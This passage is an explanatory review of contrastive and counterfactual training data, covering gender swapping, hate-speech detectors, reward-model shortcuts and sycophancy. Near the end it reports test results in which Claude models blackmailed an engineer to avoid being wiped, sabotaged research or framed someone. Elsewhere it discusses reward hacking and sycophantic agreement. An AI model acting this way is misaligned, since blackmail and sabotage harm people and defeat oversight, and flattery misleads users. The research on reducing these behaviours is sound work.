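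They solved this by swapping names too. Using US records of first names since 1879, they paired 2,500 male names with 2,500 female ones, matching each pair on how common the names are and how strongly each is associated with one gender. Gender association matters because if a swap turns Taylor, which both men and women use, into John, some male Taylors simply become male Johns. Frequency matters because if a swap turns James into Sybil, the rare name appears in so many contexts typical of men that it becomes a new sign of men.

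They also replaced duplication with substitution, which swaps each document with probability one half and keeps only one version. Duplication gives a corpus unnatural statistics, because it makes almost every word occur an even number of times.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested these methods on word vectors by taking the words most associated with one gender before treatment and measuring how strongly they still clustered by gender afterwards. Swapping names as well as words reduced the clustering by 49% on average, and no other method they tried did nearly as well. Even so, a classifier could still recover the original gender association of 88.9% of such words in vectors trained on Wikipedia.

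Later work on coreference also favours swapping names over replacing them with placeholders. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out that real texts contain names, so a model trained on placeholders will still encounter names' gender associations when it is used. *Counter-GAP* (2023) found that swapping names reduced bias more than using placeholders.

Many languages raise a further difficulty, because other words have to agree with a noun's gender. In Spanish, a skilled male engineer is "el ingeniero experto" and a skilled female one is "la ingeniera experta", so a program that changes only the noun produces bad Spanish. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, solved this in four steps:

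1. Analyse the sentence's grammar and reduce each word to its dictionary form.
2. Change the gender of one noun.
3. Work out which other words must change to agree with it.
4. Put every word into its new form.

The third step uses a model of agreement. It scores how well the genders and numbers of each pair of grammatically linked words fit together, multiplies the scores, and favors leaving words unchanged. Zmigrod and colleagues compared its output with sentences that native speakers had converted by hand. Not counting the noun itself, about 90% of the words had the right form in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. Most of those words needed no change, though, and of the ones that did, the program identified only about 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew. It had trouble with phrases such as "an engineer and writer" because it couldn't determine whether both nouns described one person.

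Zmigrod and colleagues measured stereotyping by comparing a language model's log-probabilities for the masculine and feminine versions of phrases such as "the good engineer". For that phrase, the masculine version's log-probability was higher by 3.7 after training on the original text and by 2.0 after training with their swaps. After training with single-word swaps, the gap was about 3.9, and the model gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" a higher probability than either correct phrase. Across Spanish, Hebrew, French and Italian, their method reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average.

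Learned rewriters have since replaced word lists for some of this work. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) describes one that was trained on a large set of human-annotated rewrites and improved fairness with little loss of performance. Some pairs in the older lists were poor, such as Lu and colleagues' pairing of "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a word for men. Strictly pairing male and female words also leaves out non-binary people.

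### When a prediction should stay the same

Swapped copies train a model to be invariant, so that its prediction for a text stays the same when only an irrelevant property changes, such as a pronoun's gender or a film's genre. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) studied how to achieve this without edited examples. Ordinary data contain only one version of each text, so nobody can use them to check invariance directly. But an invariant model's predictions must follow a statistical pattern that people can test for in ordinary data, and training can penalise departures from that pattern. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

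Take a film review, where the writer's rating comes first and the text expresses it. Suppose 70 of 100 horror reviews are negative and 40 of 100 reviews of romances are. A perfect model calls 70% of the first group and 40% of the second negative. A penalty that demanded equal rates would force it to make at least 30 mistakes. The right requirement is that the predictions don't depend on genre among reviews with the same rating:

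f(X) is independent of Z, given the label Y

Now suppose the task is to predict from a review's text whether readers will vote it helpful. Here the text causes the label, and the irrelevant property is whether the review is cheerful. Perhaps people who buy books write cheerful reviews and also hand out votes freely. Cheerful reviews then get extra votes whatever their quality, so a gloomy review that does well has probably earned it by being better written. A model that judges only the writing should therefore score the gloomy reviews higher among those voted helpful, and the previous requirement would punish it for this. The right one compares all cheerful reviews with all gloomy ones:

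f(X) is independent of Z

This holds when a hidden common cause links Z to the label. If the link instead comes from how the data were selected, the first requirement applies again, provided that Z gives no other information about the label.

Veitch and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with each penalty. In one experiment, they planted a cue in Amazon reviews by altering the words "the" and "a", then reversed the cue in the test copies. The label was the star rating, which causes the text, so the penalty should compare reviews with equal ratings. At its best setting, this penalty reduced the share of predictions that changed with the cue to 1.4%. The other penalty reduced it to 2.8% at best and badly damaged accuracy. On natural reviews labeled by product category, the wrong penalty made the model more sensitive to changes of sentiment than it was with no penalty.

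They also tested MNLI, where the label causes the text, with Z as the presence of a negation word. The penalty that matches this causal direction greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where accuracy was lowest, but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The other penalty didn't help.

A model can satisfy the statistical pattern without being invariant on each text, which gives real edited pairs one advantage. Even perfect invariance can make a model discard useful evidence. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, and readers may find the detail useful. A model that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore the detail that comes with it, even though that detail is good evidence in every setting.

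### Training detectors of sexism and hate speech

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, tested label-flipping edits on sentiment, sexism and hate speech. For sentiment they used the film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues. For sexism they used 2,854 tweets and other short texts, and crowdworkers had rewritten some of the sexist ones to remove the sexism. The hate-speech data had about 12,000 original posts and nearly 11,000 edits by experts, who turned hateful posts into non-hateful ones and the reverse.

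They sorted the edits into two kinds. A *construct-driven* edit changes the thing the task is about, which they took to be words of praise or blame for sentiment, gender words for sexism, and words for groups for hate speech. For example, one edit changed "Females should not commentate on sport" to "AI should not commentate on sport". A *construct-agnostic* edit makes a more general change, such as adding a negation. By this definition, 98% of the sentiment edits and 79% of the sexism edits were construct-driven, but only 23% of the hate-speech edits were. More than half of the hate-speech edits changed words of praise or blame.

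The models trained with edits saw the same number of examples as the others, because the edits replaced original posts. Edits made up half of the training data for sentiment and hate speech and a quarter for sexism. These are BERT's macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for the two labels:

| Task | Same source, originals only | Same source, with edits | Other source, originals only | Other source, with edits |
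|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Training on edited examples lowered the score on text from the training source and raised it on text from elsewhere, especially for sexism detection. Construct-driven edits worked best for sexism, and a mixture of edit types worked best for hate speech.

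Sen and colleagues then looked at which words a simple word-counting classifier relied on. After training with edits, it relied less on words such as "football" to detect sexism and more on gender words. They counted this as progress because gender words were on their list of features relevant to the task. But most sentences about women aren't sexist, and a detector that gives "women" more weight may wrongly flag more of them.

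### False alarms on harmless posts

Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested for this problem. One of their test sets kept only the out-of-domain posts that contain a gender word or a group term. The other was HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short cases that includes harmless sentences about the same groups. This table gives the percentage of posts that BERT flagged:

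| Test | Training | Sexist or hateful posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with gender words | Originals | 36 | 16 |
| | With edits | 67 | 37 |
| Posts with group terms | Originals | 56 | 36 |
| | With edits | 76 | 43 |
| HateCheck, sexism | Originals | 43 | 32 |
| | With edits | 59 | 49 |
| HateCheck, hate speech | Originals | 65 | 24 |
| | With edits | 87 | 8 |

In three of the four tests, the models trained with edits caught more abuse and also flagged more harmless posts. Part of this is real learning, since on posts with gender words the gap between the flagging rates for abusive and harmless posts grew from 20 points to 30. But on the sexism part of HateCheck the gap went from 11 points to 10, so the model had become more likely to answer "sexist" without getting better at telling sexist sentences from harmless ones.

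This tradeoff looks better on the test sets than it would in use, because about half of the test posts with gender words are sexist. If only 50 in every 1,000 posts mentioning women were sexist, then at the rates in the table, a model trained with edits would catch about 16 more of those 50 and wrongly flag about 200 more of the other 950. Some of the wrongly flagged posts would be by women describing sexism they have experienced.

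The sexism data probably encouraged this, because workers only edited sexist texts into harmless ones, often by deleting the gender word. Nobody edited harmless texts about women while keeping them harmless. Suppose a gender word appears in 80% of the sexist texts, 40% of the harmless originals and 20% of the edits. If the edits replace half of the harmless originals in a balanced training set, the sexist share of texts with a gender word rises from 67% to 73%, which strengthens the link between gender words and sexism that causes the false alarms.

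A small example shows why the kind of edit matters. Under a simple definition, a post is hateful if it is hostile and aims its hostility at a protected group:

| Sentence | Names a group | Hostile | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| I can't stand immigrants | yes | yes | yes |
| I can't stand my brother | no | yes | no |
| I adore immigrants | yes | no | no |

Removing the group from the first sentence gives the second. A model trained only on such pairs can label them all correctly by flagging any mention of a group, but it will then wrongly flag the third sentence. Removing the hostility from the first sentence gives the third. Flagging any hostility is enough to label these pairs correctly, but it fails on the second sentence. Training on both kinds of pair rules out both shortcuts.

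The exception in the results fits this account. Most hate-speech edits changed words of praise or blame, and the model trained on them, unlike the model trained without edits, did not flag HateCheck sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as hateful.

Sen and colleagues also trained BERT on construct-driven edits alone, on construct-agnostic edits alone and on equal shares of both. Models trained on construct-driven edits had the most false alarms on HateCheck, and the mixture reduced them without lowering F1 for hate speech. The published figures for this comparison come from posts that share a source with the training data, where the benefit was modest and the mixture still gave more false alarms than training without edits. For sexism, the false-alarm rate was 29% with construct-driven edits, 25% with the mixture and 21% without edits. For hate speech the rates were 8%, 2% and zero,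 but only 40 of those posts were harmless, so 8% is about three posts.

### Human edits against machine ones

Editing abusive posts by hand is unpleasant as well as slow, which is an extra reason to automate it. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits for detecting sexism and hate speech with edits by Polyjuice, Flan-T5 (an instruction-following model from Google) and ChatGPT. They trained RoBERTa on equal amounts of data from each source and assumed that every machine edit had flipped the label, as anyone skipping human checks would have to.

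Human edits gave the best results on hate speech from other sources, and ChatGPT's edits did almost as well. For sexism, a mixture of human and machine edits did best. Edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 gave poor results.

Two of the researchers then labelled 600 machine edits by hand, without seeing the originals. They found that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate-speech edits had not changed the label. Flan-T5, for instance, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is still a stereotype. ChatGPT failed less often, on 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate-speech ones. Its hate-speech edits still helped, which is surprising because they made up half of the training data, so about a fifth of all the labels must have been wrong.

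The models also edited too little or too much. On average, people changed 6.7 words or word pieces when editing a hate-speech post. Polyjuice and Flan-T5 changed two or three, often too few to alter the meaning, while ChatGPT changed 14.5, which is closer to writing a new post.

Human edits did not avoid the false-alarm problem. To make a harmless post hateful, editors often add a group term. Sen and colleagues found that these edits were especially easy for a model to learn, and warned that this strengthens the link between the group and the hateful label.

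### Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity

A hate-speech detector that flags "I adore immigrants" is over-sensitive, because it reacts to a feature that doesn't change the correct label, in this case the mention of immigrants. An under-sensitive model ignores a feature that does change the label. Training only on edits that flip the label can make a model over-sensitive, because every edit it sees matters, while training only on edits that preserve the label can make it under-sensitive, because it never sees an edit that matters.

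There is less evidence for the second risk. Gender is often a good clue in coreference, as when a text names a woman and then refers to her as "she". In Zhao and colleagues' development tests, replacing names with placeholders removed this clue and lowered the neural system's F1 on OntoNotes from 67.7 to 66.4. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found a larger loss from a method that subtracts gender from word vectors directly. On news text, it raised the error rate on legitimate analogies such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece" from 9.3% to 27.1%. Vectors trained on swapped text did better than the untreated ones, probably because a swap keeps "nephew" and "niece" distinct and changes only the words around them.

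Under-sensitivity also occurs in current language models that were not trained on contrastive edits. In November 2026, Wang and Song filled in each of 421 HateCheck sentence templates with seven groups, so that only the group changed. They tested four models from Chinese developers, all with a balanced accuracy above 95% on HateCheck. For each hateful template, they compared the error on the sentence about one group with the average error on the same sentence about the other six.

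Two of the models missed hateful sentences about women more often, by 8.3 percentage points for Hy4 Preview and 4.4 for DeepSeek Flash. Hy4 labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of one person, but labeled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The corresponding gaps in false alarms mostly disappeared once the sentences were identical apart from the group named. The remaining gaps came largely from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck tests for only some groups.

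The same models were over-sensitive to hostility in general. All four labelled "You are human garbage" as hate speech, but HateCheck labels it non-hateful because it attacks no group.

Wang and Song also tried adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The gap for women shrank only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition doesn't mention immigration status, and Hy4 missed more attacks on immigrants when given it, so its gap for them grew from 2.9 points to 6.7.

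An obvious way to reduce gaps like these is to train on examples whose group terms have been swapped without changing the label. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes generating such data to fine-tune a detector. But someone has to decide which swaps preserve the label. The Dutch paper treats some groups, such as Sikhs, as irrelevant to hate speech in Dutch society. In HateCheck, changing "women" to "immigrants" preserves the label according to the dataset's annotations, but not according to a literal reading of its definition of hate speech.

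## Contrastive pairs in training reward models

Almost every model discussed so far was a classifier, which picks one label from a short list. A chatbot writes free text, so an edit has no label to flip. The nearest equivalent is a judgement that one answer is better than another, and a reward model learns to make such judgements. It reads a question and an answer and scores the answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one, then use its scores to train the chatbot. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the chatbot learns to write answers that exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

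The usual loss comes from a 1952 model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. Let Δ be the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. The probability that the preferred answer wins is

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

and the loss on the pair is −log σ(Δ). It is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2.

### Shortcuts in preference data

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five features that a reward model might mistake for quality: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which means flattering the user or agreeing too readily. In 2,500 training pairs for a widely used family of reward models, annotators preferred the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had one. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

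To test how these features affected reward models' preferences, they had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than a rewrite with its original, so that both texts would carry the language model's writing habits. Four reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of such pairs. On average, the features correlated positively with the models' preferences (0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (−0.12). Lists were an exception, because people preferred them about as strongly as the models did.

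### How Crome builds its pairs

Removing a shortcut usually requires knowing what it is, and a reward model may have more shortcuts than anyone can list. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead lists the qualities that should matter in a response. Its method, Crome, first appeared in 2025. Crome uses a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write new preference pairs from about 60,000 pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset.

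One of their examples is a request for a table of two possible causes of global warming. The preferred answer explains how greenhouse gases trap heat. The rejected one names the gases without explaining why they warm the planet, and ends by pointing to another table that doesn't exist. Crome processes the pair like this:

1. The language model names five qualities that matter for this question and weights them. Here they are accuracy (0.30), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.20), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.10).
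2. For each quality, it lists things that raise or lower it. Leaving out how a cause leads to warming, for instance, lowers accuracy.
3. It rewrites the preferred answer five times, making one quality worse each time. The less accurate copy claims that the gases "make the sky brighter".
4. It rewrites the rejected answer five times, improving one quality each time. The more accurate copy adds that the gases trap heat.
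5. It checks that each rewrite changed the intended quality substantially and left the others alone. Nine of the ten rewrites in this example passed. The more concise copy of the rejected answer failed.

Srivastava and colleagues give formatting as a typical shortcut, but "format" is on this list of genuine qualities. Both classifications are reasonable, since the user asked for a table. Whether a feature is spurious can depend on the question, so a fixed list of shortcuts would sometimes penalise a good answer.

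The rewrites are not perfectly minimal either. An answer that explains more is usually longer, so a pair that rewards the explanation also rewards length. Crome therefore adds pairs labeled as ties, which serve the same purpose as the label-preserving edits in gender swapping. To make a tie, it takes two answers to the same question and pairs both with an unrelated one. For example, it places two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century comedy under a question about computer cables. Neither answers the new question, so neither should score higher, however much they differ in length or style. The answers are not rewritten, so their quality can't be altered by accident in a rewrite.

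They also tried two kinds of rewritten tie. The labels are:

| Pair | Question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer and a copy with one quality made worse | Original | Preferred answer wins |
| Rejected answer and a copy with one quality improved | Original | Improved copy wins |
| Two answers to the same question | Unrelated | Tie |
| An answer and its paraphrase | Original | Tie |
| Preferred answer and the rejected one rewritten to match its qualities | Original | Tie |

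### What the loss rewards

Pairs with a winner use the ordinary loss. For ties, the loss is

T(Δ) = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The total is the sum of the two, with equal weight on each. (The published formula has an extra minus sign in front of the tie term. Taken literally, it would reward large gaps between tied answers, so it is presumably a misprint.)

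A reward model that scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features shows why both kinds of pair are necessary. Δ depends only on the features that differ between the two answers, so training on a pair changes only those features' weights. In classification, by contrast, label-flipping edits push the weight of an unedited feature towards zero and can make a model ignore good evidence. Training on a pair that differs only in accuracy leaves the weights on both completeness and length unchanged. Lowering the weight on length requires pairs that differ in length without a matching difference in the label, which the ties provide.

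Crome then discards the pairs that a reward model trained on the original data already handles well. It keeps a tie only if that model gives one answer more than a 70% chance of winning. In these ties, the model prefers one irrelevant answer to another, most likely because it relies on a shortcut. The final training set is about 3.5 times the size of the original.

The 2025 preprint also has a theorem, left out of the published version, which implies that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features. The proof assumes that changing a quality never changes a spurious feature, which is not true of length and explanation.

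### Results on standard and altered tests

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with a reward model trained on the original pairs alone, and with RRM, a rival that adds answers borrowed from other questions. All three start from Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, and read both answers before choosing one. RewardBench is a standard set of questions with a better and a worse answer. reWordBench alters the RewardBench texts in ways that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrasing them or adding odd spacing. These are the percentages of pairs that each model ranked correctly, except in the last three rows, which give scores on the newer RewardBench 2:

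| Test | Original pairs | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (same source) | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, harder chat questions | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench, better answer at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.5 | 67.7 | 83.2 |
| reWordBench, average | 60.0 | 63.9 | 73.1 |
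| RewardBench 2, overall | 58.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 33.8 | 37.5 | 31.9 |
| RewardBench 2, maths | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.8 |

Crome did no better than the plain model on text from the same source as its training data but considerably better on other text, the same pattern as with edited film reviews. The best evidence that it weakened a shortcut is in the row where the better answer is much shorter. A model that favours long answers does badly there, and Crome beat the plain model by almost 20 points. On RewardBench 2, however, Crome scored below the plain model on following precise instructions and on maths.

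On reWordBench, Crome beat RRM on 21 of the 23 alterations, by 9.1 points on average, but three of the four that add a jailbreak prompt (text meant to trick a model into accepting harmful requests) account for about 60% of the total gain. The median gain was 5.6 points. The worst result was 31.1 points below RRM, on an alteration that appends the wrong program to the right one and vice versa. This should not change the verdict, because code placed after a function has returned never runs.

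Crome's advantage over RRM was smaller in other settings. On RewardBench, it fell from 5.3 points to 2.0 for a reward model that scores each answer separately. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 1.1 and 2.6 points for the two designs. With 20,000 pairs from a stronger preference dataset, Crome led by 1.9 points on reWordBench.

Srivastava and colleagues also measured what each kind of added pair contributes. These are the gains over RRM, in points:

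| Added pairs | RewardBench | Harder chat questions | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rewrites only | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| With ties on unrelated questions | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| With paraphrase ties | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| With ties matched on quality | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |

Their own figures contradict their claim that every kind of tie did better than using only rewrites that change a quality. The two kinds of rewritten tie added nothing on RewardBench, and the ties on unrelated questions added nothing on reWordBench. Most of the improvement came from the rewrites that change a quality. The ties on unrelated questions did help on harder chat questions, where they recovered nearly 8 points.

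A model could learn to score the unrelated-question ties correctly by ignoring style only when both answers are off topic. It would still score the longer of two relevant answers higher. This could explain why these ties helped unevenly, though Srivastava and colleagues did not test it.

Two of their controls address objections from earlier sections. One objection is that extra data could explain the gain. They gave RRM 50% more training pairs, which cost about as much as Crome's rewrites, and its RewardBench score stayed at 82.6%. When Crome was trained on a third less data, it still scored 86.0%. The other objection is that a model able to write the contrasts could do the task itself. As a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 85.0% on RewardBench, about 3 points below the 9-billion-parameter model trained on its rewrites. But its prompt had no list of qualities or special instructions, so a more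 carefully prompted judge might have closed the gap.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers, a chatbot trained with the Crome reward model won 78.5% of comparisons, and one trained with the plain reward model won 77.7%. After the benchmark corrected for answer length, the win rates were 59.9% and 52.4%. ODIN, a method that separates length from quality inside the reward model, roughly halved the length of answers, but its corrected win rate was only 41.5%, so suppressing one shortcut too strongly can evidently do more harm than the shortcut itself.

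### Other tests and a rival use of edits

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a simpler kind of contrastive training on their five features. They took preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. They then continued training existing reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones.

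After training on contrastive pairs, the reward models' disagreement with human judges fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the models had not been favouring these two features more than people did. Overcorrection is likely with this design because every new pair has the feature only in the losing answer, which teaches the model that the feature is bad instead of irrelevant. The smaller changes are uncertain because each figure is based on 100 questions.

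The models' average score on RewardBench barely changed, so such training can fix a particular fault without making a reward model better overall. Crome's larger gain on RewardBench may come from teaching the model both what good answers look like and which features to ignore.

Neither study compares edited pairs with an equal number of ordinary ones while keeping everything else the same. *RewardExplainer* (2026) includes a control of this kind. It mixes data constructed to remove a reward model's biases with an equal amount of ordinary preference data, and trains the baseline on the same total amount of ordinary data.

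Edits can also help without entering the training set as examples. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to give less weight to training pairs that the model seems to judge by surface features. It applies simple rules to strip features such as formatting from the preferred answer, then measures how far that answer's lead over the rejected one changes. If the lead drops from 2.0 to 1.4, the pair gets a sensitivity of 0.6. A penalty is added if the preference reverses. The original pair's weight in the loss is 1 minus the sensitivity, with a minimum of 0.1, so the pair in this example has a weight of 0.4.

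This raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where surface features are misleading. The gain is large, but guessing would also give 50%. The 8-billion version rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, and its overall score on RewardBench 2 was unchanged (67.9% and 68.0%). When the weights were calculated only once, before training, the smaller model's score on the hard part fell to 38.5%, below the baseline. A pair that encourages a shortcut at one stage of training may be harmless at another, which is a problem for any method that chooses its edits in advance.

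### Making the user's opinion irrelevant

Sycophancy gives a clearer test of whether narrow examples can teach a general rule. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) worked without a reward model, directly on Flan-PaLM, a family of chat-style Google models with 8 to 540 billion parameters. One test used 2,500 plainly wrong sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the prompt stated no opinion, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of the sums. When the prompt presented the user as a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too.

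The training examples come from 17 existing classification datasets. Each labelled example becomes a claim that is either true ("this movie is great" is positive sentiment) or false (the same sentence with "is not"). A fictional professor agrees or disagrees with the claim, and the model has to say whether it is true. The professor's opinion is unrelated to the correct answer, so the model can't use it to predict the answer, just as it can't use the word "horror" to predict sentiment in a balanced set of film reviews.

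Before training, they removed every claim that the model got wrong when the prompt contained no opinion. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the correct answers look random to it, and it can't learn to judge claims by their truth instead of the opinion. The 62-billion-parameter model was close to perfect on the sums after training on the filtered data, but behaved erratically without the filter. The 8-billion model ended up agreeing with all the wrong sums even with the filter, perhaps because the filter had kept claims that it only guessed right.

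The training data had no arithmetic or questions of opinion, but the effect carried over to both. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research, which have no correct answer, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. BERT's training on swapped sentences similarly carried over to other constructions, and both cases seem to depend on the model already having the relevant knowledge. But the tests shared much of the training format, including a user who introduces himself and states a view, and a choice between agreeing and disagreeing, so they provide little evidence about flattery in ordinary conversation.

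Later evidence is limited. *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures* (Wang, 2024) reports that a similar treatment made GPT-4o less sycophantic, but the experiment used only 100 true-or-false questions. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, acting as judges, preferred the more sycophantic of two answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Using such judges to choose training data could bring back the sycophancy that the synthetic examples removed.

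### Training close to the test and far from it

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared narrow and broad training on a much messier kind of behaviour. The paper comes from Anthropic, whose Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent learns from emails that an engineer is about to wipe it and is having an affair, which gives it the chance to blackmail him. Two other tests offered chances to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in an average of 22% of cases across the three tests.

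Their first attempt used about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, roughly 30 million tokens, and lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses under instructions to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. These examples, in which the AI explained its choice, lowered the rate to about 3%. With 85 million tokens, it fell to about 1%.

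Another dataset contained ordinary chats in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and asks for advice, while the AI has no goal of its own and takes no action. Training on three million tokens of these chats improved the test score as much as training on the 85 million tokens of near-copies. It also gave the best result on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, where the near-copies had brought no real improvement.

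The near-copies fit more than one rule. A model can learn to behave honestly under pressure or to decline whenever a story offers a tempting crime, and both rules would give the same training loss. They would also give the same results on the test, which has the same kind of story, but a broader audit can distinguish them. For example, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas and its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which came after the change in training methods.

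The datasets differed in more than their distance from the test. Claude had rewritten every piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how the model should behave. Training on the advice chats without this rewriting left the rate at 19%, hardly better than no training. Training on data far from the test carried over only when the answers were good, and training on near-copies of the test also worked much better when the answers gave reasons. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right teaches a model more than demonstrating the action.

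None of these datasets paired a dilemma with a copy in which one changed detail made a different action right. The study's evidence on narrow examples comes from data that varied in many ways at once. It therefore doesn't show whether contrastive pairs would have stopped the model from learning the narrow rule, or whether a few such pairs could replace millions of tokens of advice. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking when the rewards themselves encourage it.
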